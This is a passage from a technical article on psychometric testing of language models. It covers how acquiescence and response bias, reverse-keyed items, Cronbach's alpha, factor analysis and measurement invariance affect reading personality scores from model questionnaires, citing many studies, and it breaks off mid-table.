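σb²/(σb² + σθ²) = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −1 means that none of the variation is bias, 0 means that half of it is, and +1 means that all of it is.

### The results for 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the same Big Five questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues used, to ten proprietary models and 46 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They presented each item in a new conversation, with no biography, and took the model's most likely answer. They compared these answers with an existing set from 20,993 people. For each trait, between 40% and 60% of the items are reverse-keyed, so there are enough items keyed in each direction to give stable means.

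| Trait | Correlation in people | Correlation in all 56 models | Without five models that gave one answer throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% in people and (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% in models. Across the five traits, it ranges from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models. Excluding the five models that gave the same number to all 300 items lowers the range for models only to about 78% to 87%.

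Larger open models were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models (three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini and one Grok) were less biased than the open models. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. Their forward and reverse means still correlated positively, though less strongly than those of the open models. Because there were only ten proprietary models, Meyer and colleagues report this correlation only as a description and draw no separate inference from it.

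They also compared each model's scores from forward-keyed items alone with its scores from reverse-keyed items alone, this time including questionnaires and tasks about risk. On a common scale, the bias averaged 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones, against 0.09 for the average person. The last figure somewhat understates the bias of most people, because one person's yea-saying cancels another's nay-saying when researchers average thousands of respondents. The comparison with the median person's bias is fairer in this respect, although random variation in that person's answers makes the bias look larger than it is. By either comparison, the leading proprietary models were closer to people than to the worst open models, but they had not reached the human level on every trait.

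### Why high internal consistency can mislead

Response bias can produce a high Cronbach's alpha even when no trait underlies the answers. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, a study of Brazilian school students, describes how acquiescence inflates correlations between items keyed in the same direction and weakens correlations between items keyed in opposite directions.

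Suppose a group of models are equally agreeable and differ only in response bias, and that bias and noise each add a variance of 0.5 to every item. On a scale of ten forward-keyed items, any two items correlate at 0.5, which gives an α of 0.91. Most psychologists would call that excellent. On a scale with five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items, recoding reverses the bias in half the items, so it cancels out of the total and α is −1.11. If the models instead had no bias and differed in agreeableness with the same variance of 0.5, α would be 0.91 on both scales. A high α is therefore good evidence of something more than response bias only when the scale has enough reverse-keyed items.

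Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 instruments, meaning scales or tasks that each measure one trait or facet. Five were the Big Five scales, and 24 came from a set of questionnaires and choice tasks about risk that 1,507 people had already completed. Choice tasks can have keying too, with the risky lottery as option A in one problem and option B in another. A model that tends to take risks will switch letters between the two problems, while a model biased toward the letter B will choose B both times.

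In the models' answers, the average correlation between an instrument's items was lower when a larger share of the items was reverse-keyed (a correlation of −0.95 across instruments). Instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 and values of α from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the inter-item correlation was close to zero, and α fell as low as −0.52 on one of the choice tasks. The relationship across instruments was weaker in people, at −0.41. People's answers were less consistent than the models' on forward-keyed instruments but much more consistent on balanced ones.

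The instruments differ in content as well as keying, but people who took the same instruments showed a much weaker pattern, so content is unlikely to explain the models' results. The confidence interval around the correlation of −0.95, from −0.98 to −0.90, is probably too narrow, because 21 of the 29 instruments are parts of five questionnaires. But the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 across ten test conditions, which included keeping earlier items in view, reversing the order of the answer options and reading the answers from token probabilities.

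*Evaluation of internal reliability in the presence of inconsistent responses* gives the same warning about surveys of people, in which fixed responses can inflate α if every item has the same polarity. Models can even look more consistent than the people they imitate. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, had 47 models answer a Lithuanian workplace survey in the character of 100 real employees. Only 13 of the survey's 68 items are reverse-keyed. The median α across its subscales was 0.88 for the typical model and 0.81 for the employees, so someone who judged quality by α would prefer the models' answers.

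Meyer and colleagues think that published reliability figures for language models, including those in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, need re-evaluating because of response bias. But bias cannot explain that study's highest figures. Its main questionnaire was the nearly balanced IPIP-NEO, on which bias lowers α, yet several models had an α above 0.95. The 50 biographies had produced real differences in the content of the answers. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) likewise found that α for the Big Five Inventory reached human levels when personas supplied the variation, and fell when a grid of parameter settings supplied it. Bias could, however, explain the oddest figure in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, an α of −0.55 for the base model PaLM 62B. When the raw answers all rise and fall together, the recoded answers tend to vary in the opposite direction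 from the rest, which can make α negative.

### What the bias share means for one model's 4.0

The finding that 81% to 90% of the variation is bias describes how models differ from one another, not how much of a single model's score is bias. The percentage would be the same if every model were one point more agreeable.

Three models could all have an agreeableness of 4.2 but biases of −0.4, 0 and 0.4. Their forward means would be 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6, and their raw reverse means would be 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2. These correlate perfectly, so the bias share would be 100%. Yet all three models would be agreeable according to their trait estimates and would score 4.2 on a balanced questionnaire. The 3% of variance that Zierahn and colleagues attribute to differences between models has the same limitation.

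Unlike these three, the models that Meyer and colleagues tested had trait estimates that mostly lay near the midpoint of the scale, whatever the trait. That is separate evidence against strong shared dispositions, at least in this set of models. But it is partly a result of including very weak models, because any model that gives the same answer to every item gets a trait estimate of exactly 3, the midpoint.

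The proportion of the differences between models' scores that comes from bias depends on keying, so it can differ from the bias share. The score contains the bias multiplied by (1 − 2p), where p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items, so bias adds (1 − 2p)²σb² to the variance of the score. With a bias share of 84%, the variance of the bias is 5.25 times that of the trait. Leaving noise aside, bias accounts for 84% of the differences in score if all the items are forward-keyed, and about 65% if eight are forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed. On the study's neuroticism scale, which has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, it accounts for about 5%.

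So the claim in the paper's title, that models' profiles are largely an artifact, is strongest for questionnaires with few reverse-keyed items. On a questionnaire with nearly as many reverse-keyed items as regular ones, most of the bias cancels out of the final score. The remaining score may still be of little use for comparing models, because the near-zero correlations between items show that trait differences are small compared with everything else that affects an answer.

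Someone with only one model's answers can use the bias estimate directly. In the example, that estimate is 0.6. If the ten items are a random sample of the items someone could have written, the 95% interval for the bias is about 0.2 to 1.0, so noise alone is unlikely to explain it. The interval for the trait estimate is just as wide, about 3.6 to 4.4.

The items themselves could still account for some of the model's apparent bias of 0.6. Perhaps the forward-keyed items describe kindnesses that nearly everyone claims, while the reverse-keyed ones describe faults that most people admit to now and then. Such differences between items don't affect the correlation across respondents, because they are the same for everyone, but they do affect a single respondent's bias estimate. People who answered the same items can serve as a baseline. If their forward mean were 4.1 and their raw reverse mean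 2.3, their apparent bias would be 0.2, and only 0.4 of the model's 0.6 would be unusual.

The formulas also assume that the bias is equally strong for both kinds of items. According to *Measuring single constructs by single items*, balanced keying removes acquiescence completely only under improbable assumptions, partly because reverse-keyed items often contain a negation. If the model's bias added 0.9 to its forward-keyed answers and 0.3 to its reverse-keyed ones, its means would still be 4.6 and 2.6, but its trait level would be 3.7. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* reports a similar problem with human respondents. A balanced 4.0 is a better estimate than an unbalanced 4.36, but balancing doesn't guarantee that the bias is gone.

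### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The covariance formula holds even if trait and bias are correlated, because the extra terms cancel. A positive correlation between F and R therefore still means that bias varies more than the trait. The formula for the bias share does require independence. If trait and bias correlated at 0.5 across models, an observed correlation of 0.68 between F and R would imply a bias share of 81% instead of 84%. Even if they correlated at 0.8, the share would be 74%. Anyone with the data can check the assumption by comparing the variances of F and R, which should be about equal if trait and bias are independent.

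A more serious possibility is that some models misread reverse-keyed items. If a model with an agreeableness of 4.6 treats every reverse-keyed item as forward-keyed, its answers to both kinds will average 4.6. The formulas will then return a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1.6, so all of its agreeableness will be counted as bias. If the invented model misread three in eight of the reverse-keyed items, its answers would fit a trait level of 4.6 and no bias.

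Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. All 14 matched people's answers less well on reverse-keyed items than on forward-keyed ones. Language models handle negation unreliably, but that may not explain the difference. When Meyer and colleagues left out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, their correlations changed by no more than 0.08.

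If misreading reverse-keyed items caused the bias, its direction should differ between scales. A typical assistant describes itself as highly agreeable and not at all neurotic, so if it misread these items on both scales, its answers would look biased upwards on agreeableness and downwards on neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues report instead that a model's bias keeps roughly the same direction and size within a questionnaire. Misreading may account for part of the bias in the weakest models, but it is a poor explanation for the bias overall.

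The temperature setting could have exaggerated the bias. At temperature 0, the model always gives its most likely answer, so a slight preference for one number can look like a strong one. Suppose an uncertain model assigns probabilities of 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20 to answers 1 to 5 on a forward-keyed item, and 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15 on a reverse-keyed one. At temperature 0, it will answer 4 to both, which implies a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1. Its average answers over many samples would be 3.15 and 2.95, which imply a trait level of 3.1 and a bias of only 0.05.

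Meyer and colleagues chose temperature 0 to eliminate sampling noise, and consider it implausible that sampling would change such large effects much. They cite *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026), in which ten open models rated words on qualities such as concreteness and morality. The correlation with human ratings was only 0.03 higher for averages of five sampled ratings than for single ratings at temperature 0. This is weak support, because agreement with people about words differs from response bias in a questionnaire. The conditions that used token probabilities are better evidence, because the link between keying and consistency held in them too.

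The result also depends on which models are compared, because a correlation across models reflects how widely they vary. Models ranging from 1 billion parameters to the leading proprietary systems differ greatly in how well they can follow a questionnaire. Among a dozen leading assistants, bias might vary much less, but so might the trait, so the share due to bias could be larger or smaller. Meyer and colleagues collected their proprietary answers in April and May 2026. By October, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė were testing newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which resembled the human sample no more closely than older ones did. Their resemblance measure doesn't measure response bias, so the check still has to be run on each new model.

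The word ratings, meanwhile, show that models can differ in more than response bias. Kriegmair and Wulff split the variation in ratings into what all the models agreed on, each model's general lean towards high or low numbers, each model's reactions to particular words, and noise. The reactions to particular words made up 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. They were also coherent, since a model's deviations on 13 kinds of rating predicted its deviations on the remaining kind better than other models' deviations did. However, reactions to words are very different from traits such as agreeableness, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict behaviour.

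### Why yea-saying does not seem to be the cause

Meyer and colleagues doubt that the bias is a general habit of agreeing, even though developers train assistants to be accommodating and Sühr and colleagues found that models often affirm both an item and its opposite. Such a habit would put nearly every model above zero, but many in Meyer and colleagues' data were below it, giving low answers to items of both kinds.

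Other studies of survey questions found the same difference between models. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), the acquiescence estimate was slightly positive for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model (1.9 on the study's scale) and strongly negative for the 13-billion-parameter one (−11.9). Braun found that models leaned towards "no" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no".

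A model that gives socially desirable answers will agree that it sympathises with people and deny that it insults them. This raises F and lowers R, which increases the trait estimate but does not change the bias estimate. Meyer and colleagues therefore conclude that social desirability cannot be the source of the bias they measured. For the same reason, their method cannot remove the effect of social desirability, and the invented model's trait estimate of 4.0 may largely reflect flattering self-description.

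A preference for particular labels could also bias the answers. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from an American census survey to 43 models, now old, and found that all of them had a substantial bias connected with the letter "A". When they averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options, the base models' results were close to random choice, and most of the differences between models disappeared.

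A researcher can test for this by giving every item in a personality questionnaire a second time with the scale reversed, so that 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement. If the invented model leans towards high numbers, its bias will change from 0.6 to −0.6 once the researcher converts the answers back, and averaging the two versions will remove it. If the model leans towards agreement, the bias will still be 0.6. Using only the reversed version does not help, because the bias still shifts the scores on all the forward-keyed items in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for half the items instead, which could separate a preference for labels from the trait even where every item is forward-keyed, but they have not tried it.

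## Check whether the items group as the theory says

Even without response bias, the average of ten answers measures agreeableness only if the ten items reflect the same attribute. If answers to "Sympathize with others' feelings" were unrelated to answers to "Insult people", a mean of 4.0 would not describe any single trait. Psychologists test whether items group together in people with factor analysis, the method behind the Big Five, and several research groups have run the same test on language models.

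### Factor analysis with four items

Suppose that many respondents answer two agreeableness items, "Sympathize with others' feelings" and "Insult people", and two extraversion items, "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet". A researcher recodes the two reverse-keyed items and calculates the six correlations among the four. A factor is an unobserved quantity that would account for some of these correlations, and an item's loading measures how closely its answers follow the factor. With everything on a standard scale, the correlation between two items that share one factor is the product of their loadings:

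r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

If all the loadings are 0.7, two items on the same factor correlate at 0.49, and items on unrelated factors do not correlate. If the respondents instead differ only in response bias, again with loadings of 0.7, the raw answers to all four items correlate positively, and recoding then reverses the answers to two of them.

| Pair of items, after recoding | Correlation if respondents differ in the two traits | Correlation if they differ only in response bias |
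|---|---|---|
| Sympathize, Insult | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Talkative, Quiet | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Sympathize, Talkative | 0 | 0.49 |
| Insult, Quiet | 0 | 0.49 |
| Sympathize, Quiet | 0 | −0.49 |
| Insult, Talkative | 0 | −0.49 |

The items group by content when respondents differ in the traits, and by the direction of keying when respondents differ only in bias.

### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

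An exploratory factor analysis doesn't assume which items belong together. The software looks for factors that would reproduce the correlations, and the researcher decides how many to keep. A common rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the factor accounts for more variance than a single item has. In the example, this rule gives two factors, each with an eigenvalue of 1.49, if the respondents differ in the traits, and one factor, with an eigenvalue of 2.47, if they differ only in bias.

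A confirmatory factor analysis starts from the theory. The researcher specifies that the agreeableness items load only on one factor and the extraversion items only on another, and the software finds the loadings that come closest to reproducing the observed correlations. Fit indices measure how close it gets:

- SRMR is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the one that the fitted model implies.
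- RMSEA measures the misfit relative to the number of restrictions that the theory imposes.
- CFI compares the theory with a baseline in which no items are related. A CFI of 0.75 means that the theory removes three quarters of the baseline's misfit.

Sühr and colleagues use the conventional cut-offs for good fit, a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06. Human answers to long personality questionnaires often fail to meet these cut-offs, partly because the theory sets hundreds of small loadings to exactly zero. Researchers should therefore compare the fit of a language model's answers with the fit of people's answers to the same items, as well as with the cut-offs.

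A good fit also doesn't show that the items group as the theory says. The two-trait theory would fit the bias column of the table perfectly if the software could let the factors correlate. The software would estimate a correlation of 1 between the factors and loadings of −0.7 for the recoded reverse-keyed items. A researcher who looked only at the fit indices would miss that the two "traits" were the same thing and that half the items loaded in the wrong direction.

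### What has to match before scores are comparable

Any comparison between a language model's score and a person's requires measurement invariance, which comes in degrees. Researchers fit the same confirmatory factor model to both groups and require progressively more of its parameters to be equal. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels.

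| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factors | Nothing numerical yet |
| Metric | Also the size of the loadings | How much the trait varies |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts (the expected answer to each item when the trait level is zero) | Average trait levels |
| Residual | Also the amount of noise in each item | Ordinary questionnaire scores |

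Suppose the loadings are the same in people and models, but the intercept of every agreeableness item is half a point higher in models because developers reward kind-sounding answers. A model would then score 4.0 where a person with the same trait level scored 3.5. The model's 4.0 could still be compared with another model's 3.7 if both models had the same intercepts, but neither score would show that the model was more agreeable than people.

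### What happened with three GPT models

In a 2025 journal article, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg compared the answers of 365 British adults with about 400 sets of answers from each of three models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. These models are now several generations old. The researchers used the HEXACO-60, which has ten items for each of six traits, including honesty-humility, and the 42-item Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which covers psychopathy, entitlement, cruelty and rage. They put both questionnaires into one prompt, without a persona, and set the temperature to a random value between 0 and 1 for each run.

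GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so Peereboom and colleagues had to leave it out of the factor analysis. For the other two models, they could analyse only the HEXACO-60, because the answers to the dark-traits items failed a preliminary check.

The confirmatory analysis of the human answers gave an SRMR of 0.08, an RMSEA of 0.07 and a CFI of 0.75, which the researchers call mediocre. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the software returned correlations above 1 between traits, which is impossible. For GPT-4, it found no solution. Both failures are worse than a low fit index because they leave no usable estimates.

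The exploratory analysis found seven factors in the human answers, and most items grouped as the theory says. It also found seven factors in GPT-4's answers and five in GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but these were mostly arbitrary combinations of items. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, similar to the bias column of the four-item example. Two small GPT-4 factors each contained only related items, from honesty-humility and emotionality. Repeating the analysis at ten fixed temperatures, with 401 runs at each, did not produce a sensible structure either.

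### What the scores alone would have suggested

The average scores alone would have suggested plausible personalities. GPT-4 scored 4.05 on agreeableness, almost the same as the invented model, while people averaged 3.24. All three models scored higher than people on extraversion, agreeableness and openness. GPT-3.5 Turbo also appeared somewhat cruel.

| Dark trait (scale of 1 to 6) | Average in people | Average in GPT-3.5 Turbo | Correlation with honesty-humility in people | In GPT-3.5 Turbo | In GPT-4 |
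|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | 1.92 | 1.68 | −0.57 | 0.41 | −0.24 |
| Grandiose entitlement | 1.70 | 1.69 | −0.50 | 0.41 | −0.22 |
| Sadistic cruelty | 1.15 | 1.68 | −0.33 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| Entitlement rage | 1.68 | 1.70 | −0.37 | 0.41 | −0.23 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's cruelty score rose with its honesty-humility score, whereas people who describe themselves as cruel tend to describe themselves as less honest and humble. Peereboom and colleagues point out that a reader who saw only the averages could have missed this and concluded that the model was unsafe.

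A more mundane explanation of the "cruel streak" fits the averages well. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored almost the same on all four traits, with standard deviations of 1.66 or 1.67. If about one run in seven gave the highest answer to every item and the other runs gave the lowest, both the average and the standard deviation would be about 1.7. The typical run would then have denied any cruelty, and the "cruel streak" would come from the minority of runs in which the model chose the top of the scale. The individual answers could show whether this happened.

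GPT-4's correlations with honesty-humility were all negative, as the theory predicts, but the HEXACO-60 items did not group into the traits that the scores were supposed to represent. A researcher who checked only the correlations would have counted them as evidence that the questionnaires worked.

Peereboom and colleagues go further and take the failed preliminary check on the dark-traits items as a sign that no latent factor lay behind them. This is doubtful, because their other checks found dark-traits items that could be predicted almost perfectly from the rest, so the answers had a lot in common. Near-duplicate answers can make the preliminary check fail, and a model that tended to choose one end of the scale would produce such answers.

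### A hundred personas and the BFI-2

Sühr and colleagues published a similar study at a 2025 conference, two years after the preprint. They first gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B the 50-item IPIP questionnaire and compared the answers with those of more than a million people who took it online. For each respondent, they recoded the answers to the reverse-keyed items and subtracted their mean from the mean of the forward-keyed items. This gap, which is 1.2 in the invented example, was close to 0 for the average person. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models, which often chose "agree" both for items describing them as extraverted and for items describing them as introverted. GPT-4's gap was larger than 89% of people's, which is unusual but within the human range.

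They then gave the models the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, under 100 personas. One persona was a vegan who practises yoga daily and works in marketing. Without a persona, the models gave the same answer to most items every time, even at higher temperatures, so the answers didn't vary enough to analyse. The results below are for items presented one at a time.

| Respondents | Average α | CFI, each trait separately | CFI, all five traits together |
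|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

GPT-4 came close to people when each trait was analysed separately, but its fit dropped much further than theirs when all five were analysed together as separate traits. That second comparison is only approximate, because the human figure for all five traits comes from the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. None of the models produced the clean pattern in which each item loads only on its own trait. *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?*, a 2023 workshop version by Dorner and colleagues, also reports that models agree with opposite items and don't show the five-factor pattern.

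Llama 2's α of 0.85 is nearly as high as the human α, but a single factor per trait fits its answers poorly. Sühr and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should not interpret α until they have shown that the items fit the structure α assumes.

Adding a factor for yea-saying brings the theory's fit to human BFI-2 answers close to the conventional cut-offs, but the software could not fit this extended theory to any model's answers. The small sample may explain some of the trouble, since too few respondents make fit indices less dependable and a solution harder to reach. Cipriani and colleagues cite guidelines that recommend ten respondents per item, or at least about 300 in total, and Sühr and colleagues had 100 personas for 60 items.

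### Why a failed structure does not rule out a trait

The results of factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha both depend on where the differences between answers come from. Faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But any one typist makes more mistakes when they speed up. Analysing 400 sessions by one typist would therefore show a different pattern from analysing 400 typists, but this wouldn't mean that the typist had no level of skill.

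Peereboom and colleagues' data were more like 400 sessions by one typist. Their runs differed only in temperature and random sampling, so if GPT-4 had a fixed level of agreeableness, it did not affect the correlations. They acknowledge that a latent structure cannot be estimated properly if a model is more like an individual than a population, but add that even then the dark traits should have correlated with honesty-humility in the usual direction. This need not follow, because a relationship between people can be reversed within one person, as in the typing example.

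Their results are therefore strong evidence against using repeated runs to validate a human questionnaire, but weak evidence against a stable disposition.

The same models can produce very different results depending on the source of variation. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Big Five Inventory and eight related scales under two kinds of persona. One used four or five random sentences of self-description, and the other used the age, education, income and similar details of 1,000 real people. With the random descriptions, GPT-4's α was at least 0.70 on all 13 scales. With the demographic profiles, it reached 0.70 on only four, and the confirmatory analysis of the Big Five Inventory failed.

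The model did not lose any traits between the two conditions. Knowing that someone is 43 and has two children gives a model little basis for deciding whether they are talkative, so most of the remaining differences may have reflected stereotypes or noise. Even with the random descriptions, the five traits correlated with one another much more strongly than they do in people.

A smaller study, *Large language models as psychometric laboratories* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026), compared GPT-4 Turbo with 111 Italian students on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. Giving the model demographic personas made its answers more varied but did not make the correlations between traits more like the students'. The similarity between the model's pattern of correlations and the students' was 0.37 without personas and 0.08 with them. Both figures are low, though the drop could easily be chance because five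 traits have only ten correlations between them.

### Why a recovered structure does not prove one

De Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024) also recovered the five factors from a language model in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*. They had GPT-4 invent 2,000 people, each with an age, a job and three short descriptions, and then had a later version of GPT-4 rate each person on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. The items grouped by trait almost perfectly. Each item's loading on its own trait was between 0.84 and 0.97 in size, no other loading exceeded 0.21, and the reverse-keyed items had the opposite sign, as expected.

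The questionnaire made this relatively easy. It has two items per trait, and each pair is nearly opposite in ordinary English, such as "is outgoing, sociable" and "is reserved". A rater who understood the words would rate an invented person high on one and low on the other, even if they knew nothing about personality research. The prompt also told GPT-4 to rate the person described, so its answers were not self-reports.

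The correlations between different traits are a harder test, because they don't follow from the definitions of the words. The invented personas matched real people poorly on this test. Extraversion and conscientiousness correlated at −0.26 in the personas, compared with 0.21 in published research on real people. Neuroticism and openness correlated at 0.29 instead of −0.12. When de Winter and colleagues generated other sets of personas, including one of film characters, these correlations changed again.

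Wang, Zhao and colleagues similarly found, in *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, that GPT-4's answers were more internally consistent than those of the real people it was imitating. Carpi and De Vincenzo cite this work for its "unrealistically pure" factors. Real people's answers group less neatly than the trait words imply, so a cleaner structure than the human one is a reason for suspicion.

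Cipriani and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the wording of the items can be enough to make them group as intended. They had GPT-4o mini impersonate about 300 British people in each of four studies and fill in a whole questionnaire at once. The prompt specified only age, gender and ethnicity, which reveal very little about most psychological traits. Yet the intended factors appeared in three of the four studies, and the simulated and human answers showed configural and metric invariance.

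The model seems to have made those answers fit together by using what it had learned about which statements tend to be true of the same person. It did not have 300 personalities. Cipriani and colleagues also cite work in which language models matched items to the right scales from their wording. This is useful for designing questionnaires, and two new scales that the researchers developed on simulated answers later achieved scalar invariance with real respondents. But metric invariance alone cannot show that a model has the trait. The simulated scores also differed from human scores in distribution and variance, so the simulated answers were poor substitutes for real people's even where the factors matched.

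Matching loadings can be cheaper still. Researchers often compare two sets of loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σλᵢμᵢ / √(Σλᵢ² × Σμᵢ²)

Suppose four items load 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on a factor in people, and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a model. The order is reversed, but φ is still 0.94 because all eight loadings are positive. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, guard against this by shuffling the items many times and recalculating φ each time. When they applied this test to 37 models' answers to the Lithuanian workplace survey, 10 models matched the human loadings on its work engagement questionnaire no better than shuffled items would.

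A better design would give the model real information about how people differ and test what it can infer from that information. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 272 people's answers to seven scales. The model is given one person's answers to a single scale and predicts their answers to the others, one item at a time. If the correlations between scales in the predicted answers matched the human ones, this would show that the model has learned how people's traits go together, which is still knowledge about people rather than a trait of the model.

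### Newer models compared with one another

The traits separate less cleanly when researchers compare models with one another than when they vary a persona. Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models and found that four of the five traits merged.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, by Plisiecki and colleagues, found something similar with a much wider set of questions. They gave 50 models, some as recent as GPT-5.4, 45 questionnaires covering personality, empathy, mindfulness, values and well-being. They presented each item separately, without a persona, and combined the answers to each questionnaire into one score, weighting items by how the models' own answers varied together. The largest dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models on these scores, and the next largest for 12.0%. The HEXACO score correlated at 0.93 with the largest dimension,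 although the questionnaire is designed to separate six traits.

To interpret the dimension, three psychology students rated 300 of the items on six qualities without seeing the models' answers. Models at one end tended to agree more with items about feelings and inner experience and less with socially desirable items. Response bias may also contribute, but a preference for high numbers alone would shift answers to all items in the same direction, whereas agreement rose along the dimension for some items and fell for others. The six qualities explained about 22% of the differences between items, leaving most of the pattern unexplained.

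In another condition, the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human. The models then differed less on some items, including ones about imagery, inner speech and empathy, than they did under the neutral prompt. A score based on such items correlated at 0.86 with the main dimension. These results fit the idea that models differ partly in how willing they are to claim experiences as their own.

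Despite these results, the differences between models may still have structure beyond one dimension. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports five factors from 240 items written for models. The factors from one half of the data closely matched those from the other half, with φ of at least 0.957. Yet a strict confirmatory analysis of the same items gave a CFI of only 0.53, about the same as Sühr and colleagues' figure for GPT-4 on all five human traits. Factors can therefore be repeatable even when the fit index is low, so a researcher who finds a low index should check whether the factors reappear in new data before concluding that there is no structure.

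Someone with a score of 4.0 from a single model cannot run a factor analysis, but they can look for the division that Plisiecki and colleagues found. "Sympathize with others' feelings" is socially desirable but also implies that the respondent has feelings, so a model might answer 3 because its developer trained it not to claim emotions. "Insult people" refers to conduct that anyone could observe. If the model's recoded answers averaged 4.6 on the items about conduct and 3.4 on the items about feelings, the 4.0 would average two different things, and the conduct items would better indicate what to look for in the model's conversations.

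## Ask what in training produced the answers

Everything a language model writes depends on its training, so the common objection that its personality scores only reflect the training data is too vague to test in this form. Ye and colleagues describe a similar debate over whether questionnaires capture meaningful patterns in models or just sophisticated statistical mimicry. Making progress requires specifying which part of the training produced the answers, and how.

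### Four versions of the projection claim

Suppose a model answers "5" to "Sympathize with others' feelings". Its training could have led to that answer in at least four ways.

| Hypothesis | How it would produce the "5" | A prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Human self-description | The model learned how people describe themselves, and most people call themselves sympathetic | Before post-training, the model's answers match people's in average, spread and correlations, and they change if it learns from different people's text |
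| Test recall | The model saw the questionnaire, its scoring key and research about it | Answers to published items differ from answers to new items with the same meaning |
| Word meaning | The model learned that "sympathize", "kind" and "helpful" go together | The more similar two items are in wording, the better their answers match, whoever the respondent is supposed to be |
| Taught self-description | Developers trained the assistant to describe itself as caring | After post-training, the model rates itself closer to the developer's description, but does not change how it rates other people |

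The word-meaning hypothesis can explain only which answers go together. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, give the example of someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true and will therefore say the same of "Tomorrow is Tuesday". The wording links the two answers but doesn't determine what day it is. Similarly, word meaning could explain why a model that claims to sympathise also denies insulting people, but not why it claims to sympathise. More than one hypothesis can therefore be true of the same score. Post-training might lead the model to claim to be caring, and word meaning might lead it to answer the other nine items consistently with that claim.

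### Human self-description

Pellert and colleagues gave the Big Five Inventory to older language models, including RoBERTa and BART, that could judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each item, they recorded how strongly the model judged that each permitted answer followed. The six English models had similar profiles, with high agreeableness and extraversion and low neuroticism. None of the models had been trained as a chatbot assistant, so that training cannot be the only source of such a profile.

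Their other results fit the human self-description hypothesis less well. On a questionnaire about morality, the models scored higher than politically moderate Americans on authority, group loyalty and purity. The people who wrote the training text may have differed from that comparison group, or the method may not recover the writers' views. To tell which, researchers would have to vary the text. Pellert and colleagues suggest comparing models with the same design and training settings but different training text.

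*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses this kind of experiment, varying the pre-training text and giving the resulting base models about 8,000 multiple-choice questions on the Big Five and three dark traits. Its central claim is that what people write about AI can become self-fulfilling when models learn from it. If so, a model's description of itself may come as much from stories and forum posts about AI as from people's descriptions of themselves.

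A simpler check for current assistants is to compare their average scores with people's. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports Big Five Inventory scores from 20 runs of each model, alongside averages from an earlier human sample.

| Trait | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People | GPT-5 minus people, in human standard deviations |
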